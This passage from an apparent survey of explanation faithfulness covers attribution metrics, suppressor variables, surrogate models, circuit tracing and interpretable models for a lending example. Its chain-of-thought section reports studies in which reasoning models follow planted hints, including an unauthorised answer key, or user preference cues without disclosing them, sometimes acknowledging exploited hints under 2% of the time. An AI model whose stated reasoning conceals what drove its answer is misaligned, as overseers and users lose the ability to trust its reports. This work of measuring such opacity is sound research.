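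The four-factor example suggests a different interpretation of part of this result. A decision tree for that rule could check a, then b, and then refuse. For the applicant with all four problems, its path {a, b} accurately records what the tree checked. Yet {a, b} has a comprehensiveness of zero, because c and d are still enough for a refusal when a and b are removed. The explanation and the measure are both correct, because comprehensiveness measures whether removing features changes the result, not whether the tree checked them.

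The weights in the image experiment raise a similar problem. They reflect how well a pixel separated the training examples, which differs from how far the output would move if that pixel changed in one image. The experiment shows that these measures can't confirm a true account of a tree's path, but it is weaker evidence that they fail to measure what they are defined to measure.

### Unrealistic inputs after features are removed

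Most of the measures involve running the model on altered inputs, some of which are unlike anything in its training data. In the mortgage example, a tester who deletes the insurance creates an applicant with a mortgage but no insurance, and the lender's files contain no such applicants. The model was never trained on such people, so if the score changes, the cause may be that the input is unusual rather than that the feature is missing.

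The same explanation can get a different result depending on how a tester removes a feature. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) reports that replacing words with a placeholder lowered comprehensiveness because the placeholder was unlike the model's usual inputs. The explanations therefore looked less faithful for a reason unrelated to their content.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues chose their two image collections with this problem in mind. In one, the background was black, so an image with part of it blacked out still looked fairly normal. In the other, the background was one of 5,640 textures, so a black patch stood out. The measures fell short on both collections, so unrealistic inputs are unlikely to be the only cause.

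One remedy is to train the model on altered inputs. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines attributions as faithful if they predict the effects of altering the input to within a stated tolerance and the model's training covered inputs altered in that way. The second condition rules out testing a model by blanking words if its training included no blanks. This remedy does little for a lender whose model is already in use, unless the lender is willing to retrain it.

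Another remedy is to avoid altered inputs. In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) propose AXE, a measure that uses only real cases. It takes the features that an explanation ranks highest, finds the cases most similar on those features alone, and uses the model's outputs for those cases to guess the model's output for the case being explained. If the guesses are usually right, the explanation has picked out features that predict what the model does.

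AXE would not have helped the applicant who bought insurance. In the lender's files, insurance predicts the black box's decisions as well as a mortgage does, so AXE gives a perfect score to an explanation that names either one. It does so because Rawal and colleagues deliberately adopt the principle that a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs should not affect the evaluation of its explanations. That principle makes sense if nobody will ever apply with a mortgage and no insurance, but it fails once applicants act on what the lender tells them, because their new applications may combine features in ways the old files never did.

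The choice between interventional and conditional Shapley values involves the same trade-off. A test can separate two features that always occur together only by using inputs in which one occurs without the other, and those inputs are unrealistic by definition. Larkfield could reduce the problem by asking someone who knows the business which unusual combinations could really occur.

Rawal and colleagues also point out that a tester can choose the alterations so that SHAP or LIME gets a perfect score by construction. More seriously, people can manipulate explanations to hide a model's actual reasons.

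### How far the measures agree

Different explanation methods often disagree about the same prediction, so researchers want a measure to choose between them. Rawal and colleagues applied four methods to a neural network's prediction that one patient had diabetes. A gradient-based method ranked family history highest, while SHAP ranked glucose highest. SHAP also gave body-mass index a negative contribution, but LIME gave it a positive one. Many developers of explanation methods don't measure faithfulness. Rawal and colleagues cite a survey of about 300 papers that introduced new explanation methods, a third of which evaluated their methods only through anecdotes.

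Faithfulness measures can agree when one method is clearly worse than the others. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* compared two kinds of Shapley value with a method that removes one word at a time, and both kinds did clearly better on all three of the paper's faithfulness measures. One plausible reason is that removing a single word has little effect if another word supports the same decision, just as removing a single factor has no effect on the four-factor refusal.

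According to *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024; published in a journal in April 2026), researchers have found that measures of faithfulness and similar properties rank explanation methods inconsistently, and that a developer could make a new method look especially faithful by choosing a measure that favors it.

Some measures are also very easy to pass. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes one that checks only whether the contributions add up to the difference between the model's output and a reference output. Methods that guarantee this total pass automatically. In Joan Pryce's table, the contributions add up to the required 0.12. If a clerk swapped the figures for rent and missed payments, the table would wrongly show missed payments counting against her when she had none, but the total would still be 0.12.

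Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, tested LIME, a version of SHAP and a simple removal method on 32 datasets, using two measures of faithfulness as well as measures of stability and complexity. More accurate models did not always have better explanations. The quality of an explanation depended mainly on the complexity of the dataset and how its features were distributed. A lender therefore can't rely on a good score from somebody else's data, or assume that its explanations are faithful because its model predicts well.

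### The charge that the field has no defined goals

Haufe and colleagues argue that the problem starts before anyone chooses a measure, because researchers usually invent an algorithm first and then look for uses, without stating which problem it solves or what a correct answer would be. They give LIME as an example. Ribeiro and colleagues never defined which features LIME should highlight, so the algorithm became its own definition of importance, and nobody can check its output against an independent standard.

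Their main example is a feature that helps a model without containing any information about what the model predicts. Suppose a model has to predict Y from two numbers, X₂, which has nothing to do with Y, and X₁, which equals Y − X₂. The best model adds them, because X₁ + X₂ = Y. If Y is 1 and X₂ is 3, then X₁ is −2 and the model correctly outputs 1. Replacing X₂ with zero changes the output to −2. Because removing X₂ ruins the prediction, any explanation that calls X₂ important scores well on a test based on removal.

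Statisticians call X₂ a suppressor variable. In a more realistic case from Haufe and colleagues, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure changes with age, a good model uses age to adjust the reading. A doctor who sees age near the top of an explanation may wrongly conclude that older people are more likely to have the disease. SHAP, LIME and several other popular methods can assign importance to suppressors, and so can simple linear models that people read directly. A weight on sex or race in a hiring model is also ambiguous, since the model may be using the attribute to score candidates or to remove its influence from another feature.

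Haufe and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is not enough for many uses of explanations, such as finding faults in data, making scientific discoveries or deciding what to change in the world. Their example supports this, but it doesn't show that the explanation is unfaithful. If a clerk changes only the entry for X₂, the model's output changes, so the output depends on that entry. But if X₂ changes in the world, X₁ changes with it and the output stays the same. An explanation can be right about the entry and still mislead someone who wants to know about the world, much as a high-fidelity surrogate can.

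Haufe and colleagues propose that developers start from what a particular group of people needs to know, turn it into a formal problem, and only then design a method. The developers would next analyse the method mathematically and test it on artificial data for which the correct explanation is known. They would improve its stability and presentation last. Shanklin and colleagues also start from the purpose of an explanation, but they look for the measure of faithfulness that suits it. Haufe and colleagues think that some purposes need facts about the data that no explanation of the model alone can supply.

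A formal definition can also show that a question can't be answered from the available data. Haufe and colleagues cite work on the smallest set of real-world changes that would reverse a model's decision, which is often what an applicant refused a loan wants to know. In general, finding this set requires perfect knowledge of how the features cause one another. A lender can't get that knowledge from loan records alone, however many it has.

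## Explanations of language models: written reasons and substitute models

LIME, SHAP and surrogate trees explain a model from the outside. A language model can also write its own explanation, in fluent English and for any audience. Suppose Larkfield tests one on loan applications. It reads Joan Pryce's file and recommends a refusal, and when a clerk asks why, it answers that her credit history is only fourteen months long. The reason is sensible, but the file also contains a colleague's note suggesting refusal, and the clerk can't tell from the reply whether the recommendation depended on the credit history, the note or something else.

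The model produces the reply as it produces any other text, by computing a probability for each possible next token, adding one token and repeating. It can draw on its earlier internal states, but the reply need not describe them. Its training text also contains many plausible reasons for refusing loans.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested whether a language model has better information about itself than an outsider could get. They trained two small models on identical examples to predict how edits to a prompt would change the behaviour of one of them. A model with special access to its own workings should predict its own behaviour better than the other model does. Neither model had this advantage. Earlier studies had mixed results, and larger models may differ.

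### Reasons written before and after the answer

An explanation written after an answer can't have influenced that answer, so it is a post-hoc explanation. Text that a model writes before its answer, known as a chain of thought, can be part of how the model computes the answer, because each new token depends on the text so far. Developers train reasoning models to write out their working at length, and these models produce a reasoning trace and a separate answer for the user.

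Reasoning that a model writes before its answer may still have little effect on that answer. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes experiments from 2023 in which researchers cut a model's reasoning short or inserted errors into it, and the model could still reach the correct answer. In other experiments from that year, models used a chain of thought to rationalise answers that came from superficial cues in the prompt.

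*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines faithfulness as how closely the written steps match the mechanisms the model used. Those mechanisms are hard to read directly, so researchers look for inconsistent behaviour. For example, a model might say yes when asked whether Pryce's debts are higher than another applicant's, and yes again when asked whether they are lower, giving plausible reasoning both times. A general tendency to answer "yes" would explain the two answers better than that reasoning does. The paper found unfaithful reasoning on standard test questions with no planted cues, although reasoning models were generally more faithful than others.

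### The hint test

The most common test plants a cue whose influence the researcher can check. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran it on 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions:

1. Ask the question without a hint and record the answer.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a randomly chosen wrong option. One hint attributes that option to a Stanford professor, and another tells the model that it chose the option in an earlier conversation.
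3. Count the hint as influential if the answer changes to the hinted option.
4. For the influential hints only, check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint. Larkfield could run a similar test by deleting the colleague's note from Pryce's file. If the recommendation changes to an approval, an explanation that cited only her credit history left out the note's influence.

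The best-known results come from Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints in 25% of the cases where they had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. When further training led a model to exploit hints more often, it acknowledged them in under 2% of cases.

Young's own rates are much higher. Written hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of these cases, or 69.7%. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size barely predicted its rate. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, nearly twice that in Anthropic's study. Young suggests that the hints were more explicit than in that study, that the model may have changed, and that the standard for an acknowledgement was broader.

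That standard makes a large difference even within one set of data. Young classified every case in two ways. One method used a pipeline that accepted any reasoning containing certain keywords, such as a reference to what the professor believed, and sent the rest to a panel of three language models. The other used a single language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint.

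| Hint | Influenced answers | Acknowledged, by the pipeline | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| A professor's opinion | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The answer that an automatic grader expects | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| An answer key obtained without authorisation | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% |
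| All | 10,276 | 82.6% | 69.7% |

Models acknowledged the professor most often according to the pipeline and second least often according to Claude. Young concludes that models are less open about social pressure than about breaking rules, but this pattern appears only in the last column. A companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), reports a third figure, 74.4%, for keywords alone. For Qwen3.5-27B, the pipeline and Claude differ by 30.6 percentage points. A published faithfulness rate therefore means little unless readers know how mentions were counted.

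Young also searched the reasoning traces and the answer texts separately for keywords. About 87.5% of the traces mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the answer texts did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young infers that models systematically suppress acknowledgement of the hint. That goes further than the evidence, because the prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, and a short answer leaves little room to explain how it was reached. Still, users who see only the answer text would seldom learn about the hint.

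### Mentioning a cue and deciding to follow it

A model can note in its reasoning that the user is a conservative, then argue for the conservative side without stating that it did so because of the user's politics. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (August 2026) applied a stricter test to 15 models with public weights, including recent ones such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. They asked two-sided questions, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees, and included a cue that indicated the user's own preference. The reasoning passed only if it recorded a decision to tailor the answer to that preference.

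They combine two rates:

unstated adoption = cue-following rate × (1 − stated-commitment rate)

The cue-following rate is the share of answers that take the side the cue favours. The stated-commitment rate is the share of those answers whose reasoning states that decision. Unstated adoption is the share of all answers that follow the cue without stating the decision. If 50 of 100 answers follow the cue and 20 of those state the decision, the stated-commitment rate is 40% and unstated adoption is 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%.

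In Young's results, Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged 68.3% of the hints that influenced its answers, and Seed-1.6-Flash only 39.7%. But hints changed Qwen's answers about twice as often (in 44.6% of runs, against 22.4% for Seed). Each model therefore followed a hint without acknowledging it in roughly 14% of runs, so a user faces about the same risk of hidden influence with either.

Gema and colleagues found that in all 15 models, the reasoning recorded the decision less often when the cue came through a tool, such as a search of the user's email, than when the same text was in the user's message. Unstated adoption was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for cues from tools. The reasoning also recorded the decision less often when the model had to infer the preference from raw material, such as browsing history, than when a summary stated it. In a separate test of 11 of the models, each identified the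 favoured side more than 80% of the time, so they could read the cues well enough. Instructing the models to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap between tools and messages in seven models and widened it in four. In some of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because unstated adoption rose for cues in the user's message.

These figures may overstate how often the reasoning leaves out a real influence, because some answers counted as following a cue without mentioning it may have matched the cue by coincidence. Each question came with cues for both sides, so a model that ignored them and always took the same side would match the cue half the time. Across all models, the answers matched the cue between 43% and 58% of the time, depending on the type of cue. Gema and colleagues reduce this problem by counting only questions on which the model took no firm position without a cue,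 but each comparison uses only one cue-free answer. The match rate was lowest for implicit cues from tools, so coincidence could account for part of the difference between tools and messages.

Anthropic, the developer of Claude Opus 4.8, wrote in 2026 that the model's verbalised reasoning reflects its later behaviour well. This concerns whether the model does what its reasoning leads a reader to expect, not whether the reasoning includes everything that influenced it. A model could follow its stated plan exactly, yet have chosen that plan because of a hint it never mentioned.

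### What a missing mention proves

If adding a hint to the prompt changes a language model's answer and the written reasoning doesn't mention the hint, the reasoning leaves out something the answer depended on, however sensible the written steps are.

Researchers must first establish that the hint caused the change. A model can give different answers to the same question, and if the wrong options are equally likely, a chance switch from the right answer will land on the hinted one a third of the time. Young turned off deliberate randomness, but small rounding differences can still change the answer when two options are nearly tied. Repeating each version of the question gives firmer evidence. Karvonen and colleagues asked Google's Gemma model 30 times about a program in which randomNum(10, 2) returns values from 2 to 11. It misstated the range 26 times, typically as 2 to 9. After they renamed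 the function's two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake once in 30 tries, a difference that chance can't plausibly explain.

Written reasoning that doesn't mention a hint may still have affected the answer. The professor's opinion, for example, might lead a model to search harder for arguments for option B, and those arguments might then decide the answer. The omission doesn't show an intention to conceal anything, since the model may have no means of detecting the hint's influence. Reasoning can also mention a hint, reject it and reach the same option independently, so Claude had to judge whether the answer depended on the hint as well as whether the reasoning mentioned it.

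Results from tests with planted hints may also be weak evidence about ordinary use. Karvonen and colleagues cite a training method that improved results by 35 percentage points on hint tests but by only 2 on ordinary benchmark questions. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* relays a more basic objection, that existing tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another and not how the model works inside. The objection is correct, but a test of outputs can still show that an explanation left out a cause. Passing such a test doesn't establish that the explanation is complete, because the test checks only the cue the researcher thought to plant.

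An alternative is to test the explanation by counterfactual simulation, with many different edits. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to write explanations of their behaviour, then asked other language models to use these explanations to predict whether particular edits would change that behaviour. The explanations helped weak predictors but made confident, specific claims that were often wrong, which misled strong predictors.

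### Two metrics that disagree about half the time

Other metrics are meant to score a written explanation without planting a cue. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) applied two of them to explanations written by four language models. On ECQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, the two metrics gave opposite results for 35.8% of Mistral-7B's explanations, 51.0% of GPT-4o-mini's, 52.3% of Llama-8B's and 54.2% of Llama-70B's. The average over six datasets was 50.4%.

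The first metric averages three scores:

- The model writes questions based on the explanation, and the score is the share of them that the explanation can answer.
- The model rewrites the explanation to support a different option, and the score is 1 if its answer then changes.
- The model names the five words that mattered most. The researchers delete them, together and then one at a time, and the score depends on how often the model responds that it lacks enough information.

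The second metric resembles the middle score. The model edits the explanation as little as possible to make it support a specific different option, then answers the question again in a new session with the edited text provided. The explanation counts as faithful if the answer switches to that option.

None of these methods directly tests what the original answer depended on. A detailed explanation can contain the answers to questions about it even if it is false. The rewriting tests show that a model follows an argument it is given, and such a model will pass even if it first chose its answer for another reason. For questions a model had got wrong, the study used explanations that the model wrote to support the correct answer, which can't describe why it chose the wrong one. Dhaini and colleagues themselves caution that the metrics don't reveal a model's hidden causal process.

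Part of the disagreement comes from how the researchers turned scores into verdicts. The second metric gives a yes or no, but the first gives a number between 0 and 1, so they called an explanation faithful on the first metric if its score reached the 75th percentile for that model and dataset. "Faithful" on that metric therefore means that the explanation scored high compared with the model's other explanations. The cut-off also didn't reliably select a quarter of them. On ECQA, 131 of Llama-70B's 310 explanations were faithful on the first metric and unfaithful on the second, so at least 42% must have reached the cut-off, presumably because many scores tied there.

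If one of two unrelated tests passes half of the explanations, the tests will disagree on half of all cases. An average disagreement of 50% is therefore about what chance could produce, and it gives no reason to substitute either metric for the other. The choice of metric also matters in practice. Dhaini and colleagues put the models' explanations into prompts as worked examples for maths problems. Choosing the explanations that did best on the first metric raised average accuracy by 7.3 percentage points over a random choice, while choosing by the second metric made almost no difference.

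### Replacing parts of the network

Some researchers study the model's internal computation instead of the reasons it writes. A transformer consists mainly of attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which process the information at each position. Individual neurons in an MLP are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. In 2024 Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda proposed the transcoder, a wider layer that imitates an MLP but has only a few components active at a time. Many of its components respond to something a person can name.

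Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the idea to a whole network at Anthropic. Each of their components reads the network's internal state at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Training minimises

Σ ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖² + sparsity penalty

where y_ℓ is the output of the original MLP at layer ℓ and ŷ_ℓ is the reconstruction of it. The penalty rises with the number and strength of the active components, so a heavier penalty gives a simpler description at the cost of a worse imitation.

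Replacing the MLPs with their reconstructions produces a replacement model, a kind of surrogate that keeps the rest of the original model. Its fidelity was modest. For an 18-layer language model, the largest version predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded tokens that the original had got wrong or had predicted with at least 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher. With thousands of possible tokens, 50% is far above chance, which it would not be for yes-or-no loan decisions. Still, a replacement that differs from the original on half of the test prompts can't be trusted to explain any particular output.

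Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt. They measure the difference between each reconstruction and the original MLP's output, add that difference back, and hold the attention patterns fixed at their original values. This makes the outputs match exactly by construction, so even a useless set of components would match if the corrections were large enough. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* also distinguishes the full replacement from this error-corrected version. Readers who see "100% agreement" need to know which version it refers to.

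The corrections appear as "error nodes" in the resulting attribution graph, a diagram of how strongly each active component raises or lowers the activity of others. An error node has outgoing connections but no incoming ones, so the graph shows its effect but not its cause. The graph explains less of an output when more of that output comes from error nodes.

In one example, the 18-layer model is given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" and completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, which run from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", through components that promote each word's first letter, to components that promote "DAG". "National" has hardly any influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it matters mainly by affecting where the model directs its attention, which their method takes as given. They also prune graphs to make them readable, which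 typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and about 20% of the explained behaviour. A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections.

Even with small error nodes, the replacement might compute the right output differently from the original, much as a surrogate tree can split on home insurance when the black box relies on mortgages. For example, suppose the original computes B from A and then C from B. A component in the replacement can write to every later layer, so one that detects A could supply both B and C directly. The sparsity penalty may favour this because it needs fewer active components. The graph would then show C depending on A alone.

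To check for such differences, Ameisen and colleagues change the original network's internal state in the direction that corresponds to a component, then test whether other components and the output respond as the graph predicts. They call the degree of agreement mechanistic faithfulness. In the A, B and C example, altering B in the original network would change C, contrary to the graph. Across their prompts, the results generally agreed qualitatively with the graphs, with some deviations. This is stronger evidence for a graph's main paths than for the exact strength of each connection.

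Outsiders can now run such checks. Neuronpedia has published replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations. The open-source program *circuit-tracer*, available on PyPI, draws attribution graphs, including their error nodes, and lets users set components to chosen values to see how the output changes.

It is less clear how much readable components help people or programs predict what a model will do. Karvonen and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation with another model and asked whether an edit to the prompt would change that model's behaviour. In some runs it could consult one of three tools that read the other model's internal states. One listed the active components found by a sparse autoencoder, a close relative of the transcoder, and the other two described the internal states in words. None of the tools improved its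 predictions. Their output nearly always covered both the edited detail and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. The descriptions from one tool included an explicit statement that the detail caused the behaviour for only 0.6% of the edits that did change the behaviour. An attribution graph consists of such connections, so it might do better, but the experiment didn't include one.

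## When readability, fidelity and complete records conflict

Even after pruning, an attribution graph for a single output can have hundreds of nodes, more than most people could follow. This looks like a case of a general problem, that an explanation can be faithful or readable but not both. The argument for that view has three premises:

1. A faithful explanation has to cover everything the output depends on.
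2. The output of a large model depends on a very large number of interacting parts.
3. People can follow only a few interacting parts.

If all three are true, no explanation of a large model is both faithful and readable.

Phillips and colleagues accept a mild version of this when they write that accuracy and meaningfulness interact. Google (2020) went further in its comments on a draft of their report. It argued that an explanation based on how all 175 billion weights in the language model GPT-3 interact would be incomprehensible to a person and infeasible to compute for every output. Google concluded that useful explanations often have to simplify, generalise or use analogies, and that NIST should ask for explanations in proportion to a system's risks. A film recommendation may need no explanation, while a system that reviews loan applications may need to follow the principles more literally.

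### What a faithful explanation has to cover

The first premise is true if a faithful explanation must reproduce the model's output for every possible input. Rao (2025) proves in *The Limits of AI Explainability* that such an explanation can't be much simpler than the model. Rao measures a model's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that gives the same outputs. If an explanation always gives the same outputs as the model, the shortest program for the explanation is also a program for the model. An explanation with a significantly shorter program must therefore differ from the model on at least one input, whatever method produced it.

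The result is weaker than it sounds, because that one input may not belong to any real applicant. The shortest program may also be far shorter than the version of the model a developer stores. For example, if Larkfield's 500 trees implemented five simple rules, those rules would explain the trees perfectly.

Rao makes the stronger claim that, for random yes-or-no functions, almost any explanation even slightly shorter than the full table of answers gets at least a quarter of the answers wrong. This can't be right as stated, because an explanation that listed 60% of the table and guessed the rest would get only about 20% wrong. The proof works for explanations up to about 18% as long as the table. However, results about random functions are a poor guide to trained models, which are useful because their outputs follow patterns.

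Joan Pryce wants to know about one decision, which should be easier to explain than the whole model. Rao confirms that the best local explanation of a given length never has a larger worst-case error than the best global one. Rao also argues that local explanations can be very short, but the proof seems to hold only for tiny neighbourhoods. Suppose a model's score can change by at most 0.1 per standard deviation of distance, and an explanation may be off by 0.02. Within 0.2 standard deviations of Pryce, "the score is about 0.27" is accurate enough, but it doesn't help her. A larger neighbourhood needs a list of values for different regions, and the proof leaves out the length of that list.

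Experiments also suggest that faithful local explanations get harder to produce as models grow. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) reports that the fidelity of LIME's linear surrogates fell steeply as the black box became more complex. The fidelity of ordinary decision trees levelled off or fell once the network had two or three layers. Trees with gradual splits kept their fidelity better, though they are harder to read than a list of yes-or-no questions.

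A more effective objection is that an explanation can make a limited claim that is entirely true. Larkfield could tell Pryce that version 4 would have approved her if she'd had twelve on-time rent payments and everything else had been the same. A clerk can check this by running the model again. The sentence is easy to read, and it is true of the whole 500-tree model without describing any of the trees. If Larkfield trains the model so that a higher income can never raise the score, it can also promise every applicant that extra income won't count against them.

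The first premise therefore combines two requirements, that an explanation say nothing false about what the output depends on and that it include everything the output depends on. Only the second conflicts with brevity. But true statements can still be useless or selective. "Your score was above our threshold" is true of every refusal, and a lender could always choose the true reason least likely to cause a complaint. Phillips and colleagues quote a stricter standard from the researcher Adrian Weller, which requires an explanation to convey a true understanding "without hiding important details", and Pryce's missing rent record is surely one of those details.

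A limit on length can also make two aims logically incompatible. In the earlier example with two complete grounds for refusal, no two-factor letter could both give a sufficient cause and tell the applicant what to fix.

### How much detail different readers can use

The third premise depends on who is reading. In an example from Phillips and colleagues, a neuroscience professor explains a finding in technical detail to a colleague but gives an undergraduate only the main points. A tornado warning leaves out why forecasters issued it, and its brevity helps people act quickly. Someone debugging a system may want a long account of its internal steps.

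Choosing the level of detail works well if the short version is true and the reader can ask for more. An explanation can then include more than it otherwise could, but no audience can follow 175 billion weights.

### Rudin's case for readable models

The second premise is about large models, and a lender may not need one. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that nobody should assume accuracy requires giving up interpretability. According to Phillips and colleagues, Rudin recommends avoiding black boxes in high-stakes decisions unless someone can prove that no interpretable model is equally accurate. A lender that relies on a surrogate has reason to follow this advice. If the surrogate sometimes disagrees with the black box, some letters will be false. If it never disagrees, the lender could discard the black box and use the surrogate to make the decisions.

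The strongest readable models for tables of data are usually generalised additive models, which give each feature its own curve. For Larkfield's six features, such a model would be

log-odds of default = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₆(x₆)

where the log-odds is a rescaled probability, b is a constant and each f is a curve. Pryce's score would be the sum of one constant and six numbers that anyone could read off the curves. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a review that Rudin co-wrote, describes these models as very powerful when developers build the curves from boosted trees. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) does this and adds terms for selected pairs of features.

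The curves might also have exposed Larkfield's mistake with the blanks. About 1,100 borrowers with no rent record are recorded as zero, alongside people who never paid on time, so the curve could show zero on-time payments as safer than one or two. A developer who saw that would have reason to check the cleaning script.

Older evidence on whether such models lose accuracy mostly supported Rudin's view. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites a finding, by then more than 15 years old, that simple models often achieved over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of 16 biopharmaceutical tasks in which readable models were slightly less accurate. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Kruschel, Hambauer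 and colleagues, 2026) compared seven additive models with seven commonly used models on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off.

Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, also counted the parts a reviewer would have to inspect: the tree leaves in a boosted model, the entries in an EBM's lookup tables, or the rules and terms in a more compact model. The figures are averages over 24 real datasets.

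| Model | Form | AUC | Parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 0.9094 | 3,051 |
| EBM | Curves and pair terms | 0.9080 | 2,278 |
| XGBoost | Boosted trees | 0.9079 | 1,674 |
| RuleFit | Weighted rules | 0.9003 | 133 |
| IAIML-R (Krishnamoorthy's) | Weighted patterns | 0.9002 | 140 |
| IAIML-A (Krishnamoorthy's) | Patterns and pair terms | 0.8980 | 134 |

The EBM ranked between one and two fewer pairs per thousand correctly than LightGBM, but it had over 2,000 parts. The compact models ranked 9 to 11 fewer pairs per thousand correctly. Part counts are only a rough guide to readability, because a person can take in a curve at a glance without reading every entry behind it, while a single RuleFit rule typically contains three or four conditions.

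The form of a readable model also has to suit the data. On an artificial dataset based on modular arithmetic, IAIML-A had an AUC of 0.710 and IAIML-R had 0.997. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for classification, which is Larkfield's kind of task. A lender therefore has to try several methods. Those that search for very sparse models took significantly longer to train.

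Larger benchmarks are less favourable to readable models. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared models on 51 datasets. On average, the best model's error was 14.4% lower than the EBM's and 8.3% lower than LightGBM's. The benchmark's ratings imply that LightGBM would beat the EBM on about 80% of datasets. These figures are compatible with Krishnamoorthy's, since a model can win often by small margins. The two averages put LightGBM's error very roughly 7% below the EBM's, which would raise an AUC of 0.91 by about 0.006.

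The best black boxes have improved since then. In Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), the best model's error on the same 51 datasets was 16.4% lower than LightGBM's, about twice the earlier gap. TabPFN-3.5 itself has 220 million parameters. The comparison doesn't include the EBM, and two datasets that models already predict almost perfectly can inflate such percentages. TabArena also splits its data at random, whereas a lender applies its model to later applicants. In another benchmark's tests on later data, tuned conventional neural networks still did best overall, though TabPFN-3.5 matched them on the smaller datasets.

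For a lender, a readable model is usually less accurate, but often only slightly. Rudin's condition is too strict if taken literally, because no experiment can prove that an equally accurate readable model doesn't exist. Larkfield could meet a practical version of it by testing several readable models on its own later loans and publishing the difference in accuracy. For language models, Google's objection still applies, since a much simpler model than GPT-3 would be considerably less accurate at many tasks.

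### How fidelity changes with size

A lender that keeps its black box has to decide how long a surrogate to use. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) expresses the choice as minimising a fidelity term plus λ times a simplicity term, where λ sets how heavily complexity counts. With the disagreement rate and the number of rules as the two costs, this becomes

disagreement rate + λ × number of rules

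Larkfield's tree has three rules for refusal and a disagreement rate of 10%. Suppose a longer tree has 12 rules and a rate of 5%. If λ is 0.01, the short tree scores better, with a total of 0.13 against 0.17 for the long tree. If λ is 0.002, the long tree scores better, with 0.074 against 0.106. The formula makes the preference explicit, but someone still has to choose λ, ideally after testing both trees on readers.

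A longer list of rules isn't always more faithful to the model. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) compares two ways of extracting rules from models that classify items in a network, such as papers linked by citations. Both methods had the same maximum tree depth.

| Dataset | AXSGC: fidelity | AXSGC: rules | LogicXGNN: fidelity | LogicXGNN: rules |
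|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAShapes | 100% | 6 | 100% | 4 |
| Cora | 90.7% | 77 | 78.6% | 318 |
| PubMed | 99.9% | 31 | 69.7% | 153 |

On a fourth dataset, AXSGC reached 83.5% with 72 rules and LogicXGNN reached 76.6% with 445. AXSGC, the paper's own method, starts from sets of features that guarantee the model's answer for one item, then builds general rules from them, but the guarantee doesn't carry over to those rules. On three of the four datasets, AXSGC had higher fidelity with fewer rules, so no value of λ would favour LogicXGNN. Much of the apparent conflict between size and fidelity there came from a poor choice of method. Still, 77 rules are too many for a letter, and their answers differ from the model's in 9.3% of cases.

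For this reason *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) argues against judging a method at a single point on the trade-off. Larkfield should plot fidelity against the number of rules and look for the point where further rules add little. Rao offers a theorem of diminishing returns in support of this practice, but it applies only beyond some unspecified length, so it gives no information about short explanations. The theorem is trivially satisfied because the error reaches zero once an explanation is as long as the model's shortest program, and stays there.

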